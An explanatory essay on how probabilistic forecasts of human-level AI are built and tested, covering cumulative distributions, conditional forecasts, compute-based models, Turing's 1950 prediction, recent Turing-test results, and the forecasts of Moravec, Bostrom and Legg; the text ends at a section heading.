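# Probabilistic forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive: how they are built and whether they can be tested

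## What a timeline forecast says

A timeline forecast is a set of probabilities for the date by which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, usually near the human level. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since 1950. Today they come from surveys of researchers, prediction websites, small groups of specialists, and computer models that extrapolate trends in hardware and software.

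Forecasters call the event human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI, among other names, and those who use the same name often mean different events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a standing panel of forecasters, defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as the human. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives dates for a different event, the arrival of a system at least as good as *top* human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

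### Reading "50% by 2040"

Someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 thinks it as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. They should be equally happy to bet on that or on a fair coin toss for the same prize. This doesn't mean they expect it in 2040 itself. Two forecasters could both say "50% by 2040" even if one is nearly certain that AI will arrive between 2038 and 2042 and the other thinks it could arrive at any time from next year to the 23rd century.

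Forecasters give a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by each year. If $T$ is the arrival date, the curve is $F(t)=P(T\le t)$. It can never fall, and its rise between two dates is the probability of arrival between them. Reading the curve from a probability to a year gives percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which that chance reaches 50%.

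An invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 25% by 2034, 50% by 2040, 75% by 2054 and 90% by 2077. (These figures come from a log-normal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, with a median wait of 14 years and a spread of $\sigma=1$.) Half the probability falls within the first 14 years, and the rest is spread over generations. Real forecasts tend to be skewed the same way, because AI that does not yet exist cannot arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late.

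A single lopsided forecast can have three different "typical" dates, because its mode, median and mean differ. In the invented forecast, the mode, the single most likely moment of arrival, is in early 2032. The median is the end of 2040. The mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by probability, is early 2050, because a few very late dates make the average later. The forecaster gives a 16% chance of arrival by the mode and a 69% chance by the mean.

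Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (2026). The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to quoting any single year because most listeners take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

In January 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, reported that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that they had compared the mode of an earlier forecast with the output of a new model, run with every input at its median. That output can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of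 2030, a smaller change than the headlines implied.

### The chance of never

The invented forecast eventually reaches 100%, but many forecasters reserve some probability for human-level AI never arriving. Suppose the forecaster puts 20% on never, and the dates above hold *if* it does arrive. Every point on the curve then drops to four fifths of its original height, and the curve levels off at 80%.

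| Chance that AI has arrived | Year, if it ever arrives | Year, with 20% on never |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2031 |
| 25% | 2034 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2046 |
| 75% | 2054 | 2091 |
| 90% | 2077 | no such year |

Including the 20% chance that AI never arrives hardly changes the early percentiles, but it moves the late ones by decades or leaves them without a date. The median "if it happens" is 2040, while the plain median is 2046, because a 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which AI arrives (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If the chance of never is above 50%, there is no median date. Any chance of never makes the mean infinite, because the average then includes an infinite wait.

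The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the later 2050s. This is a rough calculation because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The heading over these results gives 2050 without mentioning the condition. The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or that the panelists can't agree it exists, as well as the chance that it never arrives.

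A median date calculated only from the futures in which a technology arrives can mislead when quoted alone, because it can move earlier even as arrival becomes less likely. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures for whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software. In 20% of them, computers never became powerful enough. Among the rest, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the arrival date were 2053, 2064 and 2080. When Sandberg used a different data set on the history of computing power, the share of failures rose to 51%, but the median among the successes moved earlier, to 2059.

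Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, later tabulated published forecasts and listed Sandberg's model with a median of 2064 and an 88% chance by 2100. But emulation arrives at any date in only 80% of the model's simulated futures, so Epoch seems to have listed figures that assume emulation will arrive, without stating that condition.

Forecasters have to use argument or judgement to set the probability that human-level AI never arrives, because AI has only one history and it is still unfolding. Medical statisticians face a version of this problem in cancer trials, even though they have data on many patients. A relapse curve that flattens out suggests that the treatment cured some patients for good. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that, among patients who have not relapsed when observation ends, no one can tell the cured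 from those who will relapse later. *No cure for cure models* adds that the tail of the curve, on which the whole inference rests, is the hardest part to estimate.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecast can be conditional on the state of the world as well as on human-level AI ever arriving. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, covers a 2014 survey of the most-cited AI scientists. Respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their answers therefore don't account for war, collapse or pandemics, which an overall probability would have to include.

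Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will slow it down, the unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

Forecasters do not always know which of the two numbers they are giving. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the group had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some authors were explicitly assuming there would be none. The group's forecasts are now "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". That is a legitimate thing to forecast, and the group thinks it more informative than guessing at policy. But if governments halted large training runs in 2028, the condition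 would not be met, and a late arrival would not count against the forecast. A loosely worded condition makes the forecast even harder to test, because after a late arrival people can argue over whether an ordinary safety review or a chip shortage was a departure from "technically feasible".

### Two ways to combine hardware and algorithms

Forecasters who want more than intuition usually break the problem into parts, most often computing power and the methods for using it. They can combine the parts in two ways, and the choice substantially affects the forecast.

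One kind of forecast treats hardware and algorithms as separate requirements. AI arrives when both are in place, so its arrival date $T$ is the later of the hardware date $H$ and the algorithm date $A$, or $T=\max(H,A)$. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that sufficient hardware exists by 2030 and a 40% chance that the right algorithms do. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If they are so strongly linked that any world with the algorithms also has the hardware, the chance rises to 40%. That is the maximum, because having both cannot be more likely than having the algorithms. If the two tended to exclude each other, the chance could fall to 30%. The result is more sensitive to the algorithm estimate in this example. Under independence, raising the hardware figure to 100% adds four percentage points, while raising the algorithm figure from 40%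 to 50% adds nine.

Progress in hardware and progress in algorithms are probably linked to some degree. Investment pays for both chips and researchers, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers need computing power to run the experiments that produce new algorithms. Sandberg's model of brain emulation has the same structure, with the three ingredients of hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Hardware came last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Epoch AI objected that better scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience. Sandberg had suggested adding this feedback, but in the published version scanning and neuroscience share only a starting date.

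This way of thinking developed partly in response to an older argument that cheap computers with the power of a human brain would exist by, say, 2040, and that human-level AI would follow within 30 years. Sandberg described this argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Critics objected to the second step because people could have a powerful enough computer without knowing what program to run on it. Sandberg noted that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had brought no comparable growth in machine intelligence, and suspected that progress was limited by the need for rare insights. If so, there will be more than enough hardware by the time the necessary insight comes.

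The other way treats better algorithms and more hardware as substitutes, since a better algorithm reaches the same result with less arithmetic. The usual measure is effective compute, which *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines as software quality times physical computation. One FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) using 2025 methods might achieve as much as ten using 2020 methods. Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software quality and physical computation.

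In another invented case, human-level AI would take 10,000 times the computation of the largest training run so far if it were built with today's methods. Physical computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows tenfold a year and closes the gap in four years. In powers of ten, hardware adds 0.6 a year and algorithms add 0.4, so hardware alone would take nearly seven years and algorithms alone would take ten. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the actual current growth rate is also about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and better algorithms together.

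Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI will require, so forecasters give probabilities for its arrival date. They assign probabilities to possible requirements and project the growth of effective compute. The probability of human-level AI by a given year is the total probability of the requirements that the projection has passed by then. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses this method, estimating the available physical FLOP from investment and hardware prices, adjusting for better algorithms to get effective FLOP, and calculating a probability for each year.

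The two approaches differ on whether more spending can make up for a missing idea. If algorithms are a separate requirement, it cannot, and a missing insight delays AGI until someone finds it. With effective compute, it can. Davidson says explicitly that the framework assumes *some* amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that AGI needs no new paradigm. Under these assumptions, AGI fails to arrive only if effective compute stops growing before it reaches the required amount. If the assumptions are wrong, the model's dates are probably too early and its probability that AGI never arrives is probably too low.

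Measurements partly support the idea that better algorithms can substitute for hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. This is a clear case of algorithms replacing hardware, but on a task that a machine could already do, so it cannot show that enough computation would produce an ability no machine has yet had.

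The exchange rate between the two also varies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale of training and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. The same essay attributes much of the measured "algorithmic" gain to better training data. The size of the gain also depends on the test used to judge whether a model has achieved the same result with less computation, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges.

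A reader given only "50% by 2040" still needs to know three things. The first is whether the numbers came from measured trends, a model's assumptions, or someone's judgment. The second is how much probability the forecaster gave to human-level AI never arriving, and whether the quoted median includes it. The third is what anyone could observe, preferably well before 2040, that would count against the forecast. This last question is hard to answer because the forecaster allowed for both arrival in 2031 and no arrival by 2041.

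## Turing's 1950 forecast and the brain-equivalent computer

Alan Turing made the earliest clear forecast and also said how to check it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he admitted he had no very convincing arguments and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

The experiment was the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass for the human, and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in "about fifty years' time" people would be able to program a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage to play so well that an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.

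The 70% describes how well the machine would play, not Turing's confidence in the forecast. He gave no probability that the forecast would come true, so people can check whether it did but can't grade it as they would a cumulative distribution.

### Storage and sixty programmers

Turing based the storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking, and would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ bits. Manchester's computer at the time held about 165,000 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of that. Speed did not seem to be a problem, because parts of 1950 machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

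Turing considered programming the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The arithmetic is 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits. The labour estimate is therefore the storage estimate divided by one person's output, which gives the time needed to fill the store by hand if the sixty people know what to write. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a machine to resemble a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments.

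The largest computers reached Turing's forecast storage of 10⁹ bits (125 million bytes) at least ten years early. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives about a million bytes for a medium-sized computer of 1980 and a billion for a supercomputer of 1990.

The systems that have passed the test so far don't support Turing's estimate that 10⁹ bits would be enough, though a much smaller program might also be able to pass. One of these systems, Llama 3.1 405B, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at one bit each, that is about 400 times Turing's figure. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and then from rewards, which is closer to Turing's child machine than to sixty people writing a program by hand over fifty years.

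### Machines pass the test

No machine had passed the Turing test by 2000. The first to pass the three-party form that Turing described were language models tested by Jones and Bergen (2026) in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds.

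Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
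|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard than Turing's 30% by testing whether interrogators could do better than chance. The interrogators could not do so against the two models with personas. Five minutes might have been too short, so the researchers ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, Llama with the persona won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

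On this evidence, Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early. Machines probably didn't reach his 30% bar much before these experiments, because interrogators in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90% of the time. But the bar is easier to reach than it seems. With online workers as interrogators, ELIZA won 20 of 73 games, too few games to distinguish its win rate from 30%. Whether GPT-4.5 reaches 30% without a persona depends on who the interrogators are.

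### Why passing did not settle the matter

Turing's 30% win rate was a guess at how well machines would be playing the imitation game by a certain date. He never said that it would amount to human-level AI. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and separately forecast that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

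The conversations are also poor evidence of general ability. Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In Jones and Bergen's first two studies, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some interrogators correctly picked out the human because that witness didn't know something that any AI would know. Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its win rate without teaching it any new skill. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

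They dispute the charge that the models won with superficial tricks, arguing that the machine in the three-party game has to seem more human than a real person taking the same test, and that slang alone is unlikely to achieve this. This seems right, and it makes the result an achievement in imitation. But a five-minute chat can't show the breadth of professional skill that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires.

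### From storage to speed

While Turing considered how much storage a thinking machine would need, the roboticist Hans Moravec began asking in the early 1970s how fast it would have to run. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls comparing the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits and estimating about 10¹² operations a second, a million times the speed of the machines AI researchers were using. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new chips.

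Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The two men disagreed about whether the necessary hardware or the necessary algorithms would arrive last.

By the 1980s Moravec had a better way to estimate the brain's speed, based on the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers can partly reproduce. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions a second. Moravec then multiplied this by the size of the brain relative to the retina. In *Mind Children* (1988) he compared the number of neurons and got 10¹³ instructions a second for the whole brain.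 In its successor, *Robot* (1999), he compared volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴.

Because computers were improving exponentially, a tenfold change from a different choice of multiplier moves the date by only three to five years, assuming speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. The choice of machine matters more. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec's 1988 dates for human-level AI were 2010 on a supercomputer and 2030 on a personal computer. Moravec expected AI researchers to wait for cheap machines, and asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial person when millions of real ones were available.

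Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. If so, a forecast of when the hardware will arrive needs no separate date for the software. Moravec's evidence was that AI stagnated for decades while research computers were stuck at about a million instructions a second. When the computers sped up in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances and programs began to recognise speech. This is suggestive, but it is one episode, and it doesn't show whether the pattern holds all the way to human level.

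The inventor Ray Kurzweil also started from the brain's operations per second. He saw computing as part of a longer acceleration in biological and technological evolution, with Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip performance) as a key input. He argued that AI would follow a similar exponential curve, with better software as part of the trend. His date for a computer passing the Turing test is 2029, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

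### Bostrom's two dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated a separate date for software. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low estimate of the brain's speed and calculated a high one from the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, and signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, each carrying perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom gives as 10¹⁷.

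The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Speeds would have to double about six times to reach the low estimate and about sixteen times to reach the high one. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines.

| Forecast | Operations a second | When hardware would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | in about ten years, with an Apollo-scale effort |
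| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Moravec, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |
| Bostrom, 1998, low | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008, in the best supercomputer |
| Bostrom, 1998, high | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024, in the best supercomputer |

For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's learning rules and letting the machine learn from experience. Experiments on young animals suggested that the cortex is flexible. When researchers rerouted the senses of newborn ferrets, for example, the hearing area became sensitive to visual features. If evolution had built in little specialised structure, neuroscientists would have less to discover. Bostrom estimated that the work would take "something like fifteen years", which meant 2012, but called this a wild guess.

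The hardware part of the forecast was fairly accurate. Moravec noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could already exceed 10¹³ operations a second, and Bostrom reported in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Bostrom had blamed AI's earlier disappointments on weak computers. On the low estimate, that explanation was becoming harder to defend, though the extra ten years allowed for access meant it could still apply until about 2015.

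In the original abstract, Bostrom promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 he added that this did not rule out a case against, and that the probability of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%. The 1998 version gave two dated ranges for hardware and a wild guess for software, but no probability that superhuman AI would arrive in that period.

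### Guesswork or a good record

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to one date for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the stated year if it was given a 50% chance, and the median expert's date if the prediction was a collection of expert opinions. If a prediction covered only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged.

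Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common. About a third of the "expert" predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a similar share of the "non-expert" ones. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were similar to those in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts predicted better than non-experts. They also criticised arguments that go straight from Moore's law to AI, naming Bostrom's paper as an example. Such arguments work only if reaching AI takes "grind", meaning enough work and money, and no new insight. The criticism is a little unfair to Bostrom, who discussed software separately, but a wild guess does little to answer it.

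Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction *rested on* expert authority, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

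Armstrong divided the predictions by profession. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These differences may only reflect who is drawn to AGI work, and they don't show that any group was more accurate. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that such selection makes collected predictions too early by roughly decades.

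The predictions still disagree widely after the correction, so most of the dates must be wrong. But "little better than guesswork" is a stronger claim than the data support, because most of the dates had not yet arrived in 2012 and nobody could measure their accuracy. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence, since a forecast of "twenty years from now" could be right in 2010 even though it was wrong in 1960.

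The AI Futures Project takes a more favorable view and thinks that forecasting from the brain's computing power has "a surprisingly good track record". It thinks the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who gives even odds of human-level AI by 2028, hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. This view has some merit, because all three tied AI to the growth of computing power long before large language models, and their testable hardware predictions came true roughly on time or early.

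However, a few remembered forecasters can't establish a track record. If sixty people each have a 5% chance of naming the right five-year period by luck, three will succeed on average, and people will remember those three. Remembered failures can be just as unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that six public predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, while a larger survey from the period was not.

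The AI Futures Project records that Moravec moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040. The first date failed, even though the hardware came early, and the second is still in the future, as are Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028. For now, Kurzweil's and Legg's dates "hold up" mainly in the sense that they are close to what the AI Futures Project expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which leans towards later dates, would judge them less favourably. Even if human-level AI does arrive in the late 2020s, the two forecasts would not be independent proofs of skill, because both relied on the same method and the same trend in computing power.

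## Shane Legg's forecast of 2009 to 2011

Shane Legg forecast the arrival of human-level AI as a probability distribution, whereas Kurzweil had given a single year for a machine to pass the Turing test. Readers can check a distribution for consistency as well as against events. Legg published his in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), when he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience and machine-learning group at University College London. He co-founded DeepMind the following year.

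### From supercomputers to algorithms

Legg started with a graph of the speed of the fastest computers over the previous fifty years, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) on LINPACK, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations. He extended the trend to about 10¹⁸ FLOPS (one exaflop) by 2020, ten times Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's speed. IBM was already discussing an exaflop machine, and Legg marked it on the graph at 2019, in grey because that was still nine years away. He also expected 10²⁰ FLOPS before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit.

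Legg concluded that hardware would probably no longer be an obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. In his forecast, algorithms are a separate requirement, probably the last to be met. More computing power could still help researchers meet it sooner, because they could use it to search for algorithms and could make do with less efficient ones.

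Legg based his expectation that the algorithms would be found largely on the brain, which looked to him like a fairly sensible AGI design. The brain learns from rewards by something close to temporal-difference learning, a method AI researchers already used. In this method, the learner keeps predicting future reward and corrects the prediction whenever events turn out better or worse than expected. Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reward-learning system within ten years, and they said they already had a pretty good idea how it worked.

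Legg called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI researchers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within the next ten years, and listed several candidates, including deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network.

That guess was roughly right about the field but less accurate about the methods. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg compared a language model's weights to the synapses of the cortex. But the transformers those models use were not on the 2009 list. Legg also said that the models still lacked episodic memory, which the brain uses to store specific events quickly.

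Legg's 2025 date for AGI is older than most of this evidence, since by 2009 he had been predicting it for ten years. He told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil. By his account, he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could exploit them more and more valuable. He also expected that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This account fits the rise of language models better than the 2009 post, which does not discuss the quantity of data, but Legg gave it after those models had succeeded. He kept the 2025 date after a year of exposure to neuroscience, which suggests that the neuroscience mostly made him more confident in it.

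### A narrow curve and a wide one

In the 2009 post Legg tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically. His most likely year stayed at 2025. His mean was 2028, because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised it, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. These figures are best read as a judgement informed by the hardware trend and the neuroscience, since he did not derive them from either.

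On 31 December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, describing it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In a written questionnaire about AI risk that year, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050.

The two statements describe different beliefs. A mode and a mean are enough to recover a whole log-normal curve, once it has a starting year. Counting from 2011, Legg's mode is a wait of 14 years and his mean a wait of 17. If the logarithm of the wait has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

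$$\text{mode}=e^{\mu-\sigma^2},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2},\qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}}=e^{3\sigma^2/2}.$$

Setting the last ratio to 17/14 gives $\sigma\approx0.36$. The median wait is the mode times $e^{\sigma^2}$, or 15.9 years. Dividing the median by $e^{1.28\sigma}\approx1.59$ gives the 10th percentile, 10.0 years, and multiplying by the same factor gives the 90th, 25.3 years. Legg was writing on the last day of the year, so one could also count from 2012, but this moves the percentiles by only a few months.

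| | Log-normal, counted from 2011 | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2021 | 2018 |
| 50th percentile | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90th percentile | 2036 | 2050 |
| Chance by 2018 | 1% | 10% |
| Chance after 2050 | 0.6% | 10% |

The two forecasts have medians one year apart, but their 90th percentiles are fourteen years apart. The questionnaire answers are also nearly log-normal, because the waits of 7, 17 and 39 years grow by a similar factor at each step. A log-normal fitted to these answers has a $\sigma$ of about 0.67, almost twice that of the other forecast. Its mode is near 2022 and its mean near 2032.

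Legg probably noticed how narrow a curve his mode and mean implied, because that curve roughly reproduces the 90% region he gave in 2009. Counted from the start of 2010, the shortest range containing 90% of its probability runs from about 2018 to 2037. The questionnaire's assumptions don't explain the gap either. They were no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development, which should make long delays less likely. Legg seems to have been much surer about the middle of his distribution than about its tail.

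A log-normal curve always rises to 100%, so this one assigns no probability to AGI never arriving, as Legg's finite mean already implied. The condition that "nothing crazy happens" excludes some of the ways AGI might never arrive, such as nuclear war. It does not obviously exclude a peaceful world in which researchers never find the algorithms, yet the curve assigns that world no probability.

The condition also matters for an overall forecast. If there were a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ended AI research for good before AGI arrived, the median would be only about a year later, at 2028, but there would be no 90th percentile, meaning no year by which AGI had a 90% chance of having arrived.

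### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected to the 90% region in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He wrote that forecasts by people of similar ability and knowledge did not seem to cluster in the same window, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were reaching different conclusions. The objection is more to the narrowness of the forecast than to its date. Legg would have had much less to explain if he had named 2025 as his best guess and spread the rest of his probability over a century.

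Some of the disagreement was large. In a survey of 26 contributors to a US National Science Foundation-backed volume on emerging technologies, the median date for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

Legg replied that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in designing AGI and also thought about the exponential growth of computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who studies all these subjects.

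Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90% figure. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. Legg thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI and found it shaky and speculative, though he admitted he hadn't had much exposure to it. Another commenter had read a fair share of neuroscience papers over the previous year and didn't get the impression that anything in them was distinctly relevant to AGI.

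Legg was right that a specialist can have good reasons to be more confident than outsiders. But he had defined the relevant specialists as people who shared most of his premises, so their agreement adds little evidence. Suppose he had met one equally qualified dissenter who gave a probability of only 20% to the years 2018 to 2036. Giving both views equal weight would cut his 90% to 55%, and to stay at 85% he would have to give the dissenter a weight of about 7%. In his own remarks on the cortex, he found it hard to say how much real progress anyone was making, which was already a reason for a wider range. The questionnaire answers are easier to defend in this respect.

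### The exaflop machine

Legg's hardware prediction for 2020 was a ten-year extrapolation, and on the measure in his graph it came close, missing by about a year and a half. TOP500's *November 2020* (2020), one of its twice-yearly rankings of the world's fastest computers, lists Japan's Fugaku first, with 442 petaflops on LINPACK, a little under half an exaflop. The first machine above one exaflop, Frontier in the United States, appears in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022) with 1.102 exaflops.

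The miss may have been smaller than it appears from the TOP500 ranking. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China by many accounts already had two exaflop systems, one of which had been running for more than a year. Neither was ranked because nobody had submitted them. Fugaku had also reached 2.0 exaflops by November 2020 on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic. In insideHPC's *ARM-based Fugaku Supercomputer on Summit of New Top500* (2020), the computer scientist Jack Dongarra declined to call it an exascale machine because most scientific applications use 64-bit numbers. But neural networks can learn with fewer bits, so the lower-precision benchmark is arguably more relevant to Legg's argument.

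The prediction of 10²⁰ FLOPS before 2030 looks much worse. The fastest listed machine in November 2026 was China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS), according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is only twice Frontier's score four years earlier, and the record would have to more than triple every year to reach 10²⁰ FLOPS in time.

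The result also depends on how computing power is measured. The LINPACK trend slowed far more than Legg expected, but the computing power available for training AI did not. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰, and AI companies have built clusters of that size.

### The proto-AGI

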